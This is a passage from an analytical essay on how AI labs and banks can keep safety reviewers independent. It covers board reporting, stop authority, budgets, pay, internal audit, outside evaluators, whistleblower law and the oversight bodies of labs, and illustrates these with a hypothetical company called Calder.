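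That duty makes it easier to speak up. A risk officer who takes a dispute to the board is normally choosing to go over her boss's head, but under this rule she would be breaking the standards if she kept quiet.

The evidence for having risk and safety teams report to the board is modest. Banks with this arrangement had better share returns in the financial crisis, but NASA's safety staff still relied on the shuttle programme for information after their head began reporting to the top of the agency. Part-time directors likewise get most of their information from executives, and they may want to deploy as much as the chief executive does.

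A duty to report disagreements only works if staff disagree in the first place. Credit Suisse's risk staff kept accepting another round of talks with Archegos, so they might never have had a disagreement to report.

These standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the OCC (2025) has proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026.

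### Stop authority and the burden of proof

Stop authority protects a team against being overruled, but its value depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that by 1 June Calder's testers have run 40 of the 200 staged attacks, and all 40 have failed. That result is consistent with an agent that no attack can fool, but also with one that 7% of attacks can fool. If the safety lead has to prove that the agent is dangerous, she has no evidence that it is, so it launches. If the product managers have to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, they need 299 failed attacks in a row, so the launch is delayed.

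The evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that launching was unsafe. If the burden of proof had been on those who wanted to launch, they would have had to show that the O-rings worked at the forecast temperature.

The 2011 bank guidance put much of the burden on the people who wanted to use a model. If checkers found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model until it had dealt with them, except under very tight constraints. The guidance allowed temporary exceptions for models that hadn't been fully checked, but suggested deadlines for finishing the checks. The 2026 version accepts that "an urgent business need" may justify using a model before the checks are finished, with limits on its use or closer monitoring, but a product manager can describe almost any release date as urgent.

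There is little evidence on what happens when control staff gain this authority. *Chief risk and compliance officers increasingly vetting business activities* describes a survey of 180 financial professionals after the financial crisis began. More of them said chief risk and compliance officers could halt particular transactions on their own authority. The article gives no figures on how often the officers did so, or whether losses fell. Respondents also expected risk departments to move closer to the business, so the officers may have gained power while becoming more exposed to the pressures that lead to conversion.

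A burden of proof can also weaken even if the written rule doesn't change. If the safety lead decides what counts as proof and wants to launch, she may decide that 40 failed attacks are enough.

### Protected budget and access

Independent funding, which Woods recommended, makes a safety team harder to dismantle. At an AI lab, the team would also need guaranteed computing power and access to unreleased models.

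Someone has to enforce such a guarantee, as the Superalignment team's complaint about computing power suggests. At OpenAI, a board committee could have checked the allocation each quarter, and any cut could have required its prior approval.

A fixed budget can also shrink relative to the work it has to cover. If Calder guarantees its reviewers 48 weeks of testing a year, each launch gets four weeks when there are 12 launches, but only about a week and a half when there are 30. The guarantee should therefore rise with the number of launches and the danger they pose.

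The evidence for protecting safety teams' budgets comes mainly from failures such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Nobody has compared labs that protect these budgets with labs that don't. A protected budget also won't make a team more critical if it already favours faster deployment, since the team could spend all the money on helping products launch sooner.

### Pay that does not depend on the launch

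Separating reviewers' pay from launches and revenue removes one motive for approving too much. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that this can change what reviewers report. American banking rules already apply this principle. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), the pay of a bank holding company's chief risk officer must be consistent with the job of assessing risks objectively.

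The 2011 bank guidance went further and suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it was. But it is hard to decide who should measure this. If product managers rate the reviewers, the cooperative ones will earn more, and if Calder counts objections, reviewers will invent some. It would be fairer to plant faults secretly and measure how many the reviewers find.

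Paying staff in shares makes the problem harder at AI labs. Calder could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, but they might earn much less than the engineers they check, and good candidates might go elsewhere. It would be cheaper to protect a reviewer by letting her keep her unvested shares after a dismissal unless the board finds that she did something wrong. In the earlier example, this rule would remove the threat of losing $1.5 million.

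None of this reaches a reviewer who has come to favour launches because she likes being useful and respects her colleagues.

### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that AI labs set up internal audit teams that answer to the board. The head of audit would tell directors how far to trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer.

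The auditors would look at how a lab decides which dangers to test for. They could attend meetings where staff discuss the results, and question interpretations that conveniently favour a launch. They would also check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. Pausing is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

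Internal audit has some chance of detecting conversion because it examines how reviewers reason as well as what powers they have. Under the 2011 bank guidance, auditors were supposed to check whether the people reviewing models had the right incentives to find and report problems. At Calder, an auditor could ask why the reviewers discounted seven successful attacks, and have someone else judge all 200.

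Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so there was no evidence from labs.

Senior managers can capture auditors too, often through informal influence, so Schuett wants outside checks as well. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and an auditor who can't follow a technical argument may have to rely on the safety team's account. Audits also take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that could have taken weeks or months more to fix.

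A lab could hire outside auditors instead of using its own staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this choice as a trade-off between independence and keeping sensitive information secure. A lab that worries about leaks will prefer its own staff, but its managers can influence them more easily than outside auditors.

### Outside evaluators with guaranteed access

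Outside evaluators don't have to please product managers and usually own no shares in the lab, so they are the best protection against an internal team that has come to favour faster deployment. For example, METR noticed that Anthropic's public wording about the speed of its research left out doubts the company had expressed privately.

But Anthropic had invited METR and decided what it could publish. An evaluator that depends on a lab's invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. Access is guaranteed only if the lab cannot respond to a harsh report by shortening the next visit, withholding files or choosing another evaluator.

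A regulator could assign and pay the evaluators, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. But there are so few qualified evaluators and so few labs that the same people would keep meeting, and they could come to share each other's views even without payments between them.

Evaluators also need access to more than the model. They may find that a model behaves well without learning that the lab has ignored much of its own safety framework. Schuett warns that a board could miss such failures too if it hears only from people who test models. He wants labs to commission separate audits of whether they follow their frameworks.

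### Protected channels for staff

Safety reviewers who are overruled need a safe way to raise their concerns elsewhere. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who manage critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses.

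SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company if a dismissed reviewer shows that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These protections cover only reports of danger from a catastrophic risk and reports that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A Calder reviewer worried about ordinary invoice fraud would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis.

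Anonymity matters because staff may fear the consequences of speaking up, as some did at Boeing. Schuett suggests internal auditors could receive anonymous reports, because they are independent of management but can keep technical secrets inside the company. From 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, which should give some idea of whether staff use their right to report to the state.

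Reporting channels mainly help people whose managers have overruled them or whose teams are losing staff. If a safety team has itself come to favour faster deployment, the channels can expose this only while someone close to the team still disagrees with it.

### What the law requires of AI developers

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed rules on who should do what. Developers that sign it agree to assign four responsibilities:

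- overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks, usually through a board committee or another independent body
- owning the risks, which falls to the executives in charge of research and products
- supporting and monitoring those executives, through someone who does not run research or products
- assuring the board that the whole system works, through internal audit or something equivalent, with outside help where appropriate.

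The code requires that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also allows a signatory to go ahead with a launch only after determining that the risks are acceptable. But the company makes that determination itself, and the code does not require it to give its safety team a veto.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers must still comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is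 higher.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a launch, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures this happens. The act largely lets the company decide the content, so a framework could give the chief executive the final decision on everything and still comply.

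The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $1 million about every eight minutes. A lab might be hurt more by the loss of trust if it were caught breaking its own published rules.

New York's RAISE Act, like the California act, relies mainly on disclosure and does not give reviewers the authority to stop a deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The agreed version requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

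### The oversight bodies that labs have

Labs have set up several bodies of their own, which differ in how independent they are and how close they are to a launch decision.

| Body | Who is on it | Its power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders whom OpenAI's leadership appoints | Recommends, but cannot stop a launch |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Members of the controlling foundation's board | Can delay a release |
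| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who may not directly hold Anthropic shares | None directly, but it elects most of the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | People inside the company | Approve plans for dangerous models, but it is unclear who prevails in a dispute |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal position. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it about problems, and it is not publicly known to have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

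Anthropic's trust, which is independent in a different way, could choose only some of the company's directors when Schuett wrote but now elects a majority. The trustees could therefore replace a board that ignored safety, but that is a slow and drastic response to one bad launch. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 share filing, the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's power can be amended.

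The people who know most about a launch usually depend on executives who want it, while the independent bodies learn about it late and second-hand. An internal audit team that reported to OpenAI's committee, or to the directors Anthropic's trust elects, could help those bodies learn about launches sooner and more directly.

### Remedies for a team that no longer objects

Most of these arrangements help reviewers who already want to object.

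| Arrangement | If managers overrule the team | If managers dismantle it | If it has converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | Helps if directors are willing to act | Protects the leader's job more than the staff | Little help |
| Stop authority and burden of proof | Strong protection | Little help without staff to use it | Little help if the team decides what counts as proof |
| Protected budget and access | Little help | Strong protection | Little help |
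| Pay separated from launches | Makes objecting cheaper, but no more powerful | No help | Removes one cause |
| Internal audit | Tells the board | Tells the board | Can detect it by re-examining decisions |
| Outside evaluators | Add a second objection | Replace some of the lost work | Strongest protection, if the lab cannot choose them |
| Protected channels | Strong help for individuals | Let staff report the cuts | Help only while someone still disagrees |

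To protect against conversion, a company needs somebody outside the team to look at the same evidence. Suppose Calder's converted reviewers have stop authority but stop only 8% of dangerous launches. Calder adds an outside evaluator who, independently of the team, finds serious faults in 60% of dangerous launches, always reports them, and can hold the launch until Calder fixes them. The reviewers and the evaluator together stop about 63% of dangerous launches.

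If the evaluator reports only half the faults it finds because it wants to be invited back, the figure drops to about 36%. Calder could reduce that temptation by letting its board choose the evaluator, paying for several reviews in advance and changing evaluators every few years. Each new evaluator would need time to learn how Calder's products work and would probably miss some faults that its predecessor would have caught.
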